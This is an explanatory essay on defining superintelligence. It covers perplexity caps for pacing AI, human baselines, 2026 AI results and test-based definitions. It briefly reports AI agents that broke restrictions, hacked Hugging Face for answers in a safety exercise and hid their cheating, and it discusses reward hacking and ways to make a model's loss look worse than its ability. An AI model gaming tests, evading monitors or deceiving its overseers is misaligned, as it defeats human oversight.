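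Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models. A cap might slow progress by less than that, because the companies in his sample were free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would probably move researchers and computers to reinforcement learning. Perplexities on web pages, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly and gave much the same result, which bears on Ord's worry about code.

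### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily get around a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, he thinks changes to training could worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker. The limit would give developers a reason to make their test results look worse than they should, the reverse of their usual incentive.

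Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

A milder trick would be enough in practice. Suppose the limit is a log-perplexity of 0.75 and a company's model scores 0.68. The company adds a meaningless token to the vocabulary and makes the model give it a probability of 10% at every step. All other probabilities shrink to 90% of their former values, which raises the log-perplexity by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The model now scores 0.785 and complies with the limit. Customers would notice no difference, because the company's software can block the token.

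An auditor who examined the model's probabilities would spot this immediately. Larsen and his co-authors, who work at AI Futures, discuss a harder case, in which a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting the next token. Such a model might do badly on the official test even if the company isn't trying to cheat. Larsen and his co-authors suggest letting auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out any hidden ability.

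Companies are also hard to compare because each uses its own test data and units. Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves are comparable, so Anthropic's numbers can't show which company is ahead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily by testing every company's models on a shared dataset.

### A push towards reinforcement learning

The third objection is that companies that obeyed the limit, unable to pretrain stronger models, could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may learn to get a good grade in a way that its developers never wanted. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and Kaplan reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

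This objection is harder to answer than the one about gaming, because better auditing wouldn't help. A company could follow the rule honestly and still end up with a less trustworthy model than it would have built otherwise. How likely this is depends on how much companies would limit their use of reinforcement learning without the rule, and they already have a strong commercial incentive to use as much as they can.

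Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could probably then build still more capable AI despite the perplexity cap. If so, the cap might not prevent superintelligence even if every company obeyed it.

They also worry about an "overhang", progress that companies have made but not used. Researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the cap was in force. Once the cap was lifted or a company broke it, models could improve very quickly. The methods might also leak to a developer that had never accepted the cap.

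They still support the proposal. A delay is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and companies might lift the limits gradually. They would prefer a version that also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

### The missing human mark

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, so they need a human baseline for their measure. The obvious way to get one is to give people the same test as the models.

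Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) did this with passages from a large collection of web pages in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. In one experiment, 60 people guessed the next token in an online game. They were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. They did worse than all four versions of GPT-3 tested, including the smallest. Even people who had practised for more than an hour did worse than every model.

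Measuring a person's perplexity is harder, because it requires a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the models' vocabulary. The researchers estimated it in a second experiment, and people again did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large, which OpenAI released in 2019.

If the human score were the threshold for human-level ability, AI would have passed it by 2019 with GPT-2, which had trouble keeping a short story coherent. A novelist can write a far better next page than GPT-2 and still be worse at guessing whether another author chose "big" or "large".

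*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the result may arise because models store more general knowledge than people do. It also warns that a system can predict the next token well and still plan poorly. During the test, the model is given the real text up to each point, even if its earlier guesses were wrong, whereas someone carrying out a plan has to continue from their own mistakes.

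GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss but very different abilities. If we instead placed the mark at the loss where models match people on other tasks, such as programming or diagnosis, its position would therefore differ between the two models, and it would have to move whenever reinforcement learning improved.

This also undermines the principle that limits could loosen as human abilities grow. If better tools made every scientist twice as productive, the perplexity of existing models wouldn't change, and no one could tell from the scale whether the limit should go from 0.75 to 0.74 or to 0.60.

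### A definition, an indicator or a speed limit

Perplexity can't define superintelligence because it measures only one skill, predicting text, while Bostrom's definition requires a large lead in virtually all domains. A biologically enhanced person could meet that definition and still be worse than GPT-2-large at predicting tokens. A pretrained model might predict text superbly but be unable to finish a long task.

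A sharp fall in perplexity is good evidence that a company's next models will be more capable, because better pretraining gives the later stages of training a stronger model to build on. But capabilities can also improve while perplexity stays flat, as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a plateau is poor evidence that progress has stopped.

Perplexity works best for pacing AI development, because a limit on pace doesn't need a human score for comparison. Companies could agree not to train a model below 0.72 on a shared test until they had reached some milestone in monitoring, much as Pachocki proposed. The milestone would then provide the comparison with people, since it depends on whether humans can still follow what the model is doing. However, extra reinforcement learning could make a model harder to monitor without changing its perplexity, so auditors would have to test monitoring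 separately for each model.

The main alternative, a limit on computing power, has a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit at that level would have missed them, because better methods had produced more capability per operation. Perplexity at least reflects improvements in pretraining methods.

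Kaplan wants companies to keep sharing their losses, but also to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measurement is the most relevant to his stated aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He would combine these measurements with Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days before using a frontier-advancing internal model for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. In late November, Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks.

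## What the definitions say about the AI systems of 2026

The AI systems of late 2026 can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet they do some office work worse than a good employee. Whether they count as superintelligent depends mostly on how a definition treats such uneven abilities.

### Mathematics beyond any human

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The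 proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

Nobody had found this proof in 167 years, so a lead on a single task could not be much larger. But Alpöge, a mathematician, found it working with Claude, and most definitions of superintelligence concern what a system can do by itself. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge.

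OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations is better evidence of what a machine can do alone, because the company credited the proof to an internal model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls it the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis was the third.

The Riemann proof is also an awkward case for Hughes and colleagues, who argued that people must be able to learn from a superintelligence's discoveries. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have learned much less about why.

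There are also few exam questions left that are hard for AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, according to QbitAI's article that month, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Tier 4 is the hardest part of this mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. Mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so a score near 100% suggests that one system can match many specialists, each in their own field, but it can't show how far the system has gone beyond them.

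Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, offers a test with more room at the top. A system has to continue a sequence such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The pattern is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, so Albania comes next. Examiners start from the pattern, which means they know the answer even if no existing system could find it. They measure difficulty by adding two quantities:

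- the number of bits a reference model needs to encode a description of the pattern, given the visible part of the sequence;
- the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to apply it.

Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work of searching for the pattern. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve models, and their success fell as difficulty rose. The hardest questions he could certify were about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model. Present systems are therefore far below the top of this scale. But the scale doesn't depend on human performance, so it can't show by itself whether a system greatly exceeds people.

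### Easy questions, answered again and again

At the other extreme, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For example, the models had to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used the results to estimate how often a model would be right all 16 times if it answered each of a family's four variants four times.

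| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

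Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The models often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. More reasoning does little to fix these errors. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

The study doesn't establish that the models are less reliable than people. Four people each answered one question from every family, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Twelve of the models scored higher on single tries. The comparison is rough because the selection of questions affected both sides. The researchers dropped any family whose original question fewer than three of the four people solved, which raised the human score, and they wrote questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong.

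Nobody measured how consistent the people were, either. If a person has a 90.8% chance of answering each of four variants correctly, and mistakes are independent, they get all four right 68% of the time.

The results still count against a claim of superintelligence, which would require greatly exceeding human performance. The models only matched a slightly careless adult at reading pictures, and a careful adult would probably get nearly all of these questions right. The models did best on mathematics and worst on vision, while people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and reasoning questions.

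### Work that needs judgment

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar weaknesses. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

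This pattern fits the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

Epoch and METR held the models to a high standard, because they judged them on work that their own staff specialize in, and those staff know what their organizations need. An ordinary adult would probably also fail to design a useful evaluation for METR. These results are therefore much better evidence about whether AI beats experts than about whether it beats people in general.

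The systems' technical abilities are uneven too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

### How much AI research AI can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

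An agent that succeeds at 46% of such tasks would complete a chain of three only about 10% of the time, assuming its failures are independent. The success rate for all research tasks of that length could be lower still, since staff presumably don't give agents tasks that look hopeless.

Benchmark scores make AI models look more capable than their developers' internal figures do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time with estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's. Real research tasks have less clearly defined goals than benchmark tasks, so this gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a benchmark estimate of one month can work unsupervised for a month.

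But agents that need help can still speed up research considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. To produce it, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the main estimate, AI would then account for roughly 70 percentage points of the 90% increase in pace.

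Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for this that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The two companies may really differ, but the 88% figure doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because an engineer who gives brief directions for a hundred AI-written changes a day is involved in all of them and still gets far more done than before. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement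 a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

None of this amounts to AI that builds its successors on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that fully autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet." METR (2026) thought it unlikely that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research and development.

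Anthropic's thresholds for concern are lower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

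### A verdict under each definition

The verdicts below apply to the best systems with public results as of early December 2026. Bostrom's book has two rows because it uses two comparison groups. The American bill has three rows, one for each of its two definitions of superintelligence and one for its list of precursor characteristics.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, compared with ordinary adults | Undecidable | AI is far ahead in many academic and technical domains but not in reading images, and Bostrom doesn't say how to count domains |
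| Bostrom, compared with the best minds | Not met | He requires a vast lead in many very general domains, and only mathematics has strong public evidence of one |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Not met | People still do better at some tasks that need judgment |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Not met | AI loses to individual experts at some work, so it also loses to large groups of them |
| Autonomous AI Scale, level 5 | Undecidable | Nobody has rated a real system, and several thresholds have no agreed value |
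| US bill, "match or exceed" humans | Met, read literally | AI at least matches ordinary adults across a broad range of tasks |
| US bill, able to disempower humanity | Undecidable | No public test measures this ability |
| US bill, precursor characteristics | Met | AI agents have broken restrictions to hack into computers, and one characteristic is enough |

The two Bostrom rows differ mainly because of the comparison group. Most adults can't prove a research-level theorem, write a compiler or translate between dozens of languages, so AI greatly exceeds them in very many domains. The exceptions are mostly tasks nearly everyone can do. The verdict therefore depends on whether an examiner treats visual perception as one domain or splits it into several, such as counting objects, reading signs and judging directions.

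The Riemann proof wouldn't meet Genewein and colleagues' definition even if Claude had worked alone, because the definition requires success at virtually all tasks. The proof does seem close to their example of an ASI, which outperforms tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. Mathematicians had spent far longer on this one. A group can rely on its best member, so if one Epoch employee writes a better report than the model, the model doesn't yet outperform large groups at that kind of work.

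"Undecidable" is a little generous for the Autonomous AI Scale. Level 5 requires a system to beat expert teams in every family of tasks, and every current model would probably fail a test battery that included designing evaluations. But the testers choose the families, and a battery without evaluation design might not expose this weakness. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace can't substitute for the scale's self-improvement coefficient, because it measures what the company's people and models achieve together.

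The bill's precursor test is the easiest to apply. The agents that escaped OpenAI's restrictions in July hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment in a safety exercise. Axios reports that they also tried to hide their cheating, which is at least evidence of another characteristic on the bill's list, deceiving humans. Genewein and colleagues cite a further sign of hacking skill. AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could give users powers they shouldn't have, and drafted patches for them. This work was legitimate, but the same skill would help an attacker.

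The conclusion about "match or exceed" is less certain, because a court could decide that "human cognitive performance" means expert performance. Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to Axios. No current system clearly meets that description, so applying it leads to a different conclusion than reading his bill literally.

The disempowerment test can't be decided in practice because nobody can safely let a system try to overthrow a government, and a simulation might miss what the system could do with real money and accomplices. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. That is some evidence that systems lack the ability, but it covers only one developer and models that are already several months old.

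Unreleased models could change several of these verdicts. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's report on its Haiku model put the company's pace at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, while METR's estimate, which includes more recent internal models, is about 1.9 times. A company might already have a system that does better at Epoch's office tasks, and the public would have no way to know.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

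In the best-known claim about a current model, Greg Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra could qualify as AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Axios reports his remark without a definition of AGI, and whether he was right depends heavily on which definition he meant.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The claim of AGI looks premature by that standard. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra didn't meet the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees, and OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October. However, Epoch is only one employer, and most jobs are nothing like AI research.

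Morris and colleagues' level 2 is a much easier standard, because it only requires a general system to match the median skilled adult. Brockman has a decent case under it, though the weak results on open-ended tasks leave it uncertain. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the claim would depend on whether GPT-6 Astra has fixed GPT-5's worst weakness, its score of zero for long-term memory storage.

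Other claims use the word "superintelligence" but rely on much narrower standards. Microsoft bases its claim of "medical superintelligence" on beating generalist physicians at diagnosis. The American bill's sponsors say today's models already show some of the bill's precursor characteristics, which would make the models illegal under the bill but not superintelligent.

The Riemann proof, though astonishing, is not enough to show that Claude is superintelligent. Sotos would call a system that could do only mathematics a savant, however good it was. Claude can do much more than mathematics, but the proof is not evidence of that. A better argument for calling it superintelligent would have to start with the tasks that Epoch's and METR's staff still do better than Claude.

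## What is gained and lost by defining superintelligence through tests

When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if people know AGI when they see it, he had seen it. Others thought the improvement was marginal. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor guess that the two camps had different kinds of work in mind. Neither could prove the other wrong, because they had not agreed on what counts as AGI. An agreed test could settle such arguments about AGI or superintelligence, but tests also cause problems.

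### Claims that someone can check

When superintelligence is defined by a test, people who disagree about whether a system qualifies know what evidence would settle the question. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of "Levels of AGI", thinks people appreciate her team's scheme for this reason. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, she calls it "a very practical, empirical definition".

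If people agree on the test in advance, they can't change the standard once they know the result. A company can't drop the tasks its model failed, and a skeptic can't demand a new ability every time a model acquires the previous one.

People can also base decisions on a test. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement in 2023 that defined AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

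A lot of money depended on whether AGI had arrived. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived and an independent panel of experts verified the declaration. Before this agreement, OpenAI reportedly made the initial decision itself, although it had a financial interest in the outcome. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones, without publicly explaining why.

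### Grading the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) is by J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, who wanted a way to judge whether a definition of AGI could settle public claims. It has five criteria:

- **Test:** competent evaluators could agree on whether a system passes.
- **Breadth:** the system must succeed across different domains, which nobody may change after seeing its results, or in conditions it wasn't prepared for.
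- **Autonomy:** the definition specifies whether the system must set its own goals.
- **Comparison:** the definition specifies the standard, including which humans the system must match.
- **Stability:** the same rule will mean the same thing in later years.

Aguilera Briones grades one example of each type of definition as high, partial or low on every criterion:

| What the definition counts | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
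|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating humans at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reaching a level of ability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching an adult's psychological profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
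| Learning new skills efficiently (the ARC-AGI puzzles) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The performance-based family, in the first row, does worst. Anyone can score a system on a particular set of tasks, but the definition doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must pass. A company can therefore choose tasks that suit its model and change them later. The definition also doesn't specify what "human" means or whether answering prompts is enough.

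Bostrom's definition is also of this type because it compares performance with that of humans. It might rate higher for breadth because it requires success in "virtually all domains", but he never specified a list of domains.

The grades matter because the same evidence can lead to opposite conclusions. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that the AI systems of 2023 to 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. A performance-based definition supports this claim if people accept that the chosen tasks are broad enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require the whole range of abilities, so the claim fails under their definition.

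Aguilera Briones alone wrote the criteria, picked the definitions and assigned these grades, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would agree. The criteria also suit one purpose, settling whether AGI has arrived. A safety official might prefer a definition that triggers precautions early, even if it causes false alarms, and a forecaster needs one tied to a measurable trend.

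Besides the grades, the framework records who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rules. A precise test may still be a poor public standard if the company that wants to pass it controls the whole process.

### When the score becomes the target

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

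Suppose developers can spend a week either improving a model's general ability, which adds 1 point to its test score, or teaching it tricks that help only on the test, which adds 3. If they care only about ability, ten weeks of work add 10 points, and the score is a fair guide to the model's ability. If a valuable contract depends on the score, they can spend the same ten weeks adding 30 points without improving the model's general ability.

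Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that AI researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and prestige, even though the scores often reflect leaked questions or training aimed at the benchmark. A law that forbids high scores reverses this incentive, so developers want their models to look worse. Kaplan warned of this problem with limits on perplexity.

Examiners can defend a test by keeping the questions secret or replacing them, but this makes scores harder to compare over time. ARC-AGI-2, for example, replaced an earlier set of puzzles that some systems had beaten with brute computing power. Aguilera Briones praises its creators for making the change openly, but gives the definition only a partial grade for stability because scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

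Goodhart's law is still a weak argument for having no test. A vague definition is even easier to exploit, because a company can choose a convenient meaning of "superintelligence" instead of training its model to pass a test.

### Tests with misleading names

A test can also fail to measure what its name suggests even if nobody cheats, which psychologists call a problem of construct validity. The $100 billion test is a clear example. Accountants can count profits, but the essayist Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, points out that a company could earn that much from a product nobody would call a mind. He also notes that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when competition from machine translation lowers her rates.

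After the First World War, the results of US Army intelligence tests alarmed Americans by putting the average adult's "mental age" at about fourteen. The psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), thought the alarm came from the word "intelligence". The tests measured one capacity, which stops growing in adolescence, while people keep gaining skill and knowledge throughout adulthood. Some competent army surgeons scored poorly. Boring wished psychologists had picked a more technical word.

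Tests designed for people may measure something different in a machine. A person who can repeat thirty digits backwards has an exceptional working memory, but a very simple program can also reverse thirty digits. Aguilera Briones points out that a century of research on human tests can't establish that the scores mean the same thing for AI.

Examiners can look for evidence that a test measures general ability by checking whether systems that score well on it also do well at work it didn't include. Epoch AI made this kind of check when it tried models on its own office tasks, and the models that lead its index of general capability did badly.

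Requiring a test can also change what a definition covers. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the decision to require measurability reflects values, because common measures help large institutions coordinate and automate their decisions. Less powerful groups sometimes resist by insisting that some things can't be measured. *Unsocial Intelligence* also notes that Bostrom often refers to the combined intelligence of all humanity, which may be impossible to test. A definition that allowed only testable comparisons would have to leave that one out, however important it is.

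### Results that depend on tools and effort

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that language models are mediocre at chess, but a model with internet access could download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. Whether the model counts as superhuman at chess depends on whether the examiners allow internet access.

Test results also depend on how many tries the examiner allows. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try will usually fail if it gets one try, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty. Examiners also have to find the instructions and software that bring out a model's abilities, and a later team may do this better.

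A pass is stronger evidence than a failure. If a system solves the problem, it has the ability, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may still have the ability, and the examiners may not have tried hard enough to elicit it. This asymmetry suits a contest in which a company has to prove that its model is superintelligent, but it is awkward for safety testing, where failure is the reassuring result.

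The remedy is to include the test conditions in the definition, such as which tools the system may use and how much it may spend. For dangerous abilities, examiners should allow at least the resources that a determined criminal could obtain. Even then, they can't rule out that someone will later find a better method.

### Answers that come too late

Some of the most convincing tests are also the slowest. A system would need about a year to show that it met Genewein and colleagues' standard. By then, the developer would probably have released several better models, and people might already have used the original one to do good or harm.

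Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem is unavoidable for AGI. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but these depend on how businesses and governments use a system after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can meaningfully judge whether a system is AGI only in retrospect.

A shorter test can give a warning before the long one is finished. Doctors similarly treat a suspected heart attack before confirming the diagnosis, although some patients turn out to have indigestion. Narayanan and Kapoor reject AGI as a milestone but still think early warning systems for recursive self-improvement are important. If regulators act on such a warning, they should present it as evidence that superintelligence may be near, since the shorter test can't establish that superintelligence has arrived.

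### Measuring beyond the human range

The physicist Percy Bridgman had a problem much like that of testing a superintelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to develop a series of new ones to measure the pressures he had reached.

AI tests often rely on human judgment. People can't easily write a question if they don't know what a correct answer would look like. And if two legal arguments are both too sophisticated for a grader to follow, the grader may choose the more persuasive one instead of the better one.

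People don't have this difficulty when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 is correct. Similarly, a computer could confirm a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if people couldn't easily read it. Games are another exception, because a spectator can see that a chess program won without understanding its moves.

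These exceptions cover only some of the domains people care about. No program can check whether a constitution is wise or a novel is profound. Companies find it easiest to train models on tasks with checkable answers, so a test limited to such tasks could make a system look much more capable overall than it is.

According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for people but impossible for AI. This test doesn't require questions beyond human ability, but it can't identify a superintelligence, because a system slightly better than people would pass it just as a vastly better one would.

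Bridgman required a new measuring method to give the same results as the old one, within experimental error, wherever both worked. Examiners could likewise use AI graders for very difficult work if the graders agreed with human experts on work the experts could judge. Such agreement would be some evidence that the graders were reliable, but they might still make mistakes on harder work that nobody could check.

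### A new test, a new concept

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman turned his experience into a general view about concepts, which became known as operationalism. He wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", where an operation is a way of measuring. For example, people measure a table with a ruler, but they work out the distance to the Moon from the time light takes to go there and back. Bridgman thought that, strictly, the two methods defined two concepts, which should have separate names. If the methods agreed wherever both worked, people had a practical reason to use the word "length" for both, but the agreement didn't prove that they were measuring the same thing.

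In 1923, Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." By that definition, Morris and colleagues' level 5 and level 5 of the Autonomous AI Scale are separate concepts, and a system could pass one and fail the other without contradiction. A reader who sees that a company has built "superintelligence" therefore needs to know which kind is meant.

Defining superintelligence strictly as passing a test has two unwelcome consequences. First, as the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, if the measuring method defines the concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the method is valid. Second, a developer that trained a weak model to pass the test would have built a superintelligence, because passing is all the definition requires.

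The other consequence is that a new test creates a new concept. If examiners replaced a fifth of their questions because they had leaked, they would naturally say that they had improved their test of superintelligence, but a strict operationalist would say that they had started measuring something else. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that defining concepts this way would multiply them endlessly and defeat one of the main aims of science, a simple and unified account of the world.

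Boring's position was milder than his famous sentence suggests. He called the definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. In 1938, Bridgman admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far" when people took his statement out of context.

### One concept with several imperfect tests

By the 1950s, psychologists had found a way to use tests without defining a concept entirely by them. In this approach, which they called convergent operationism, each test is a provisional indicator of a broader concept, and researchers look for agreement between several tests. Bostrom's description would then define superintelligence, and tests of research, persuasion, engineering and other skills would provide evidence that a system met the definition.

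This avoids the objection about new concepts. Examiners who replace the leaked questions get a better indicator of the same thing. They can also conclude that a system passed a test without being superintelligent, as most people would if a chess program passed a badly designed test.

Several imperfect tests can also be more reliable than one. If five tests each give the right verdict 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 94% of the time. The gain disappears if the tests are all wrong in the same cases, for example because the answers to all five were in the model's training data.

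When the tests disagree, someone has to decide which results matter more. Sensible people may decide differently, which brings back some of the vagueness that tests were supposed to remove. Scientists can accept this while they gather more evidence, but courts can't wait indefinitely to reach a verdict. A law would therefore need a fixed rule for combining the results, and that rule would itself be a test, open to gaming like any other. But legislators could revise the rule without claiming to have changed what superintelligence is.

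Convergent operationism also assumes that the indicators have something in common. Bridgman thought researchers had to demonstrate this. Boring found some evidence for it in people, but the uneven abilities of current AI systems make it much less certain for machines.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Brock says no one has shown that intelligence is a quantity. He relies on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones. Two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank, but no one has shown that intelligence adds up in a similar way.

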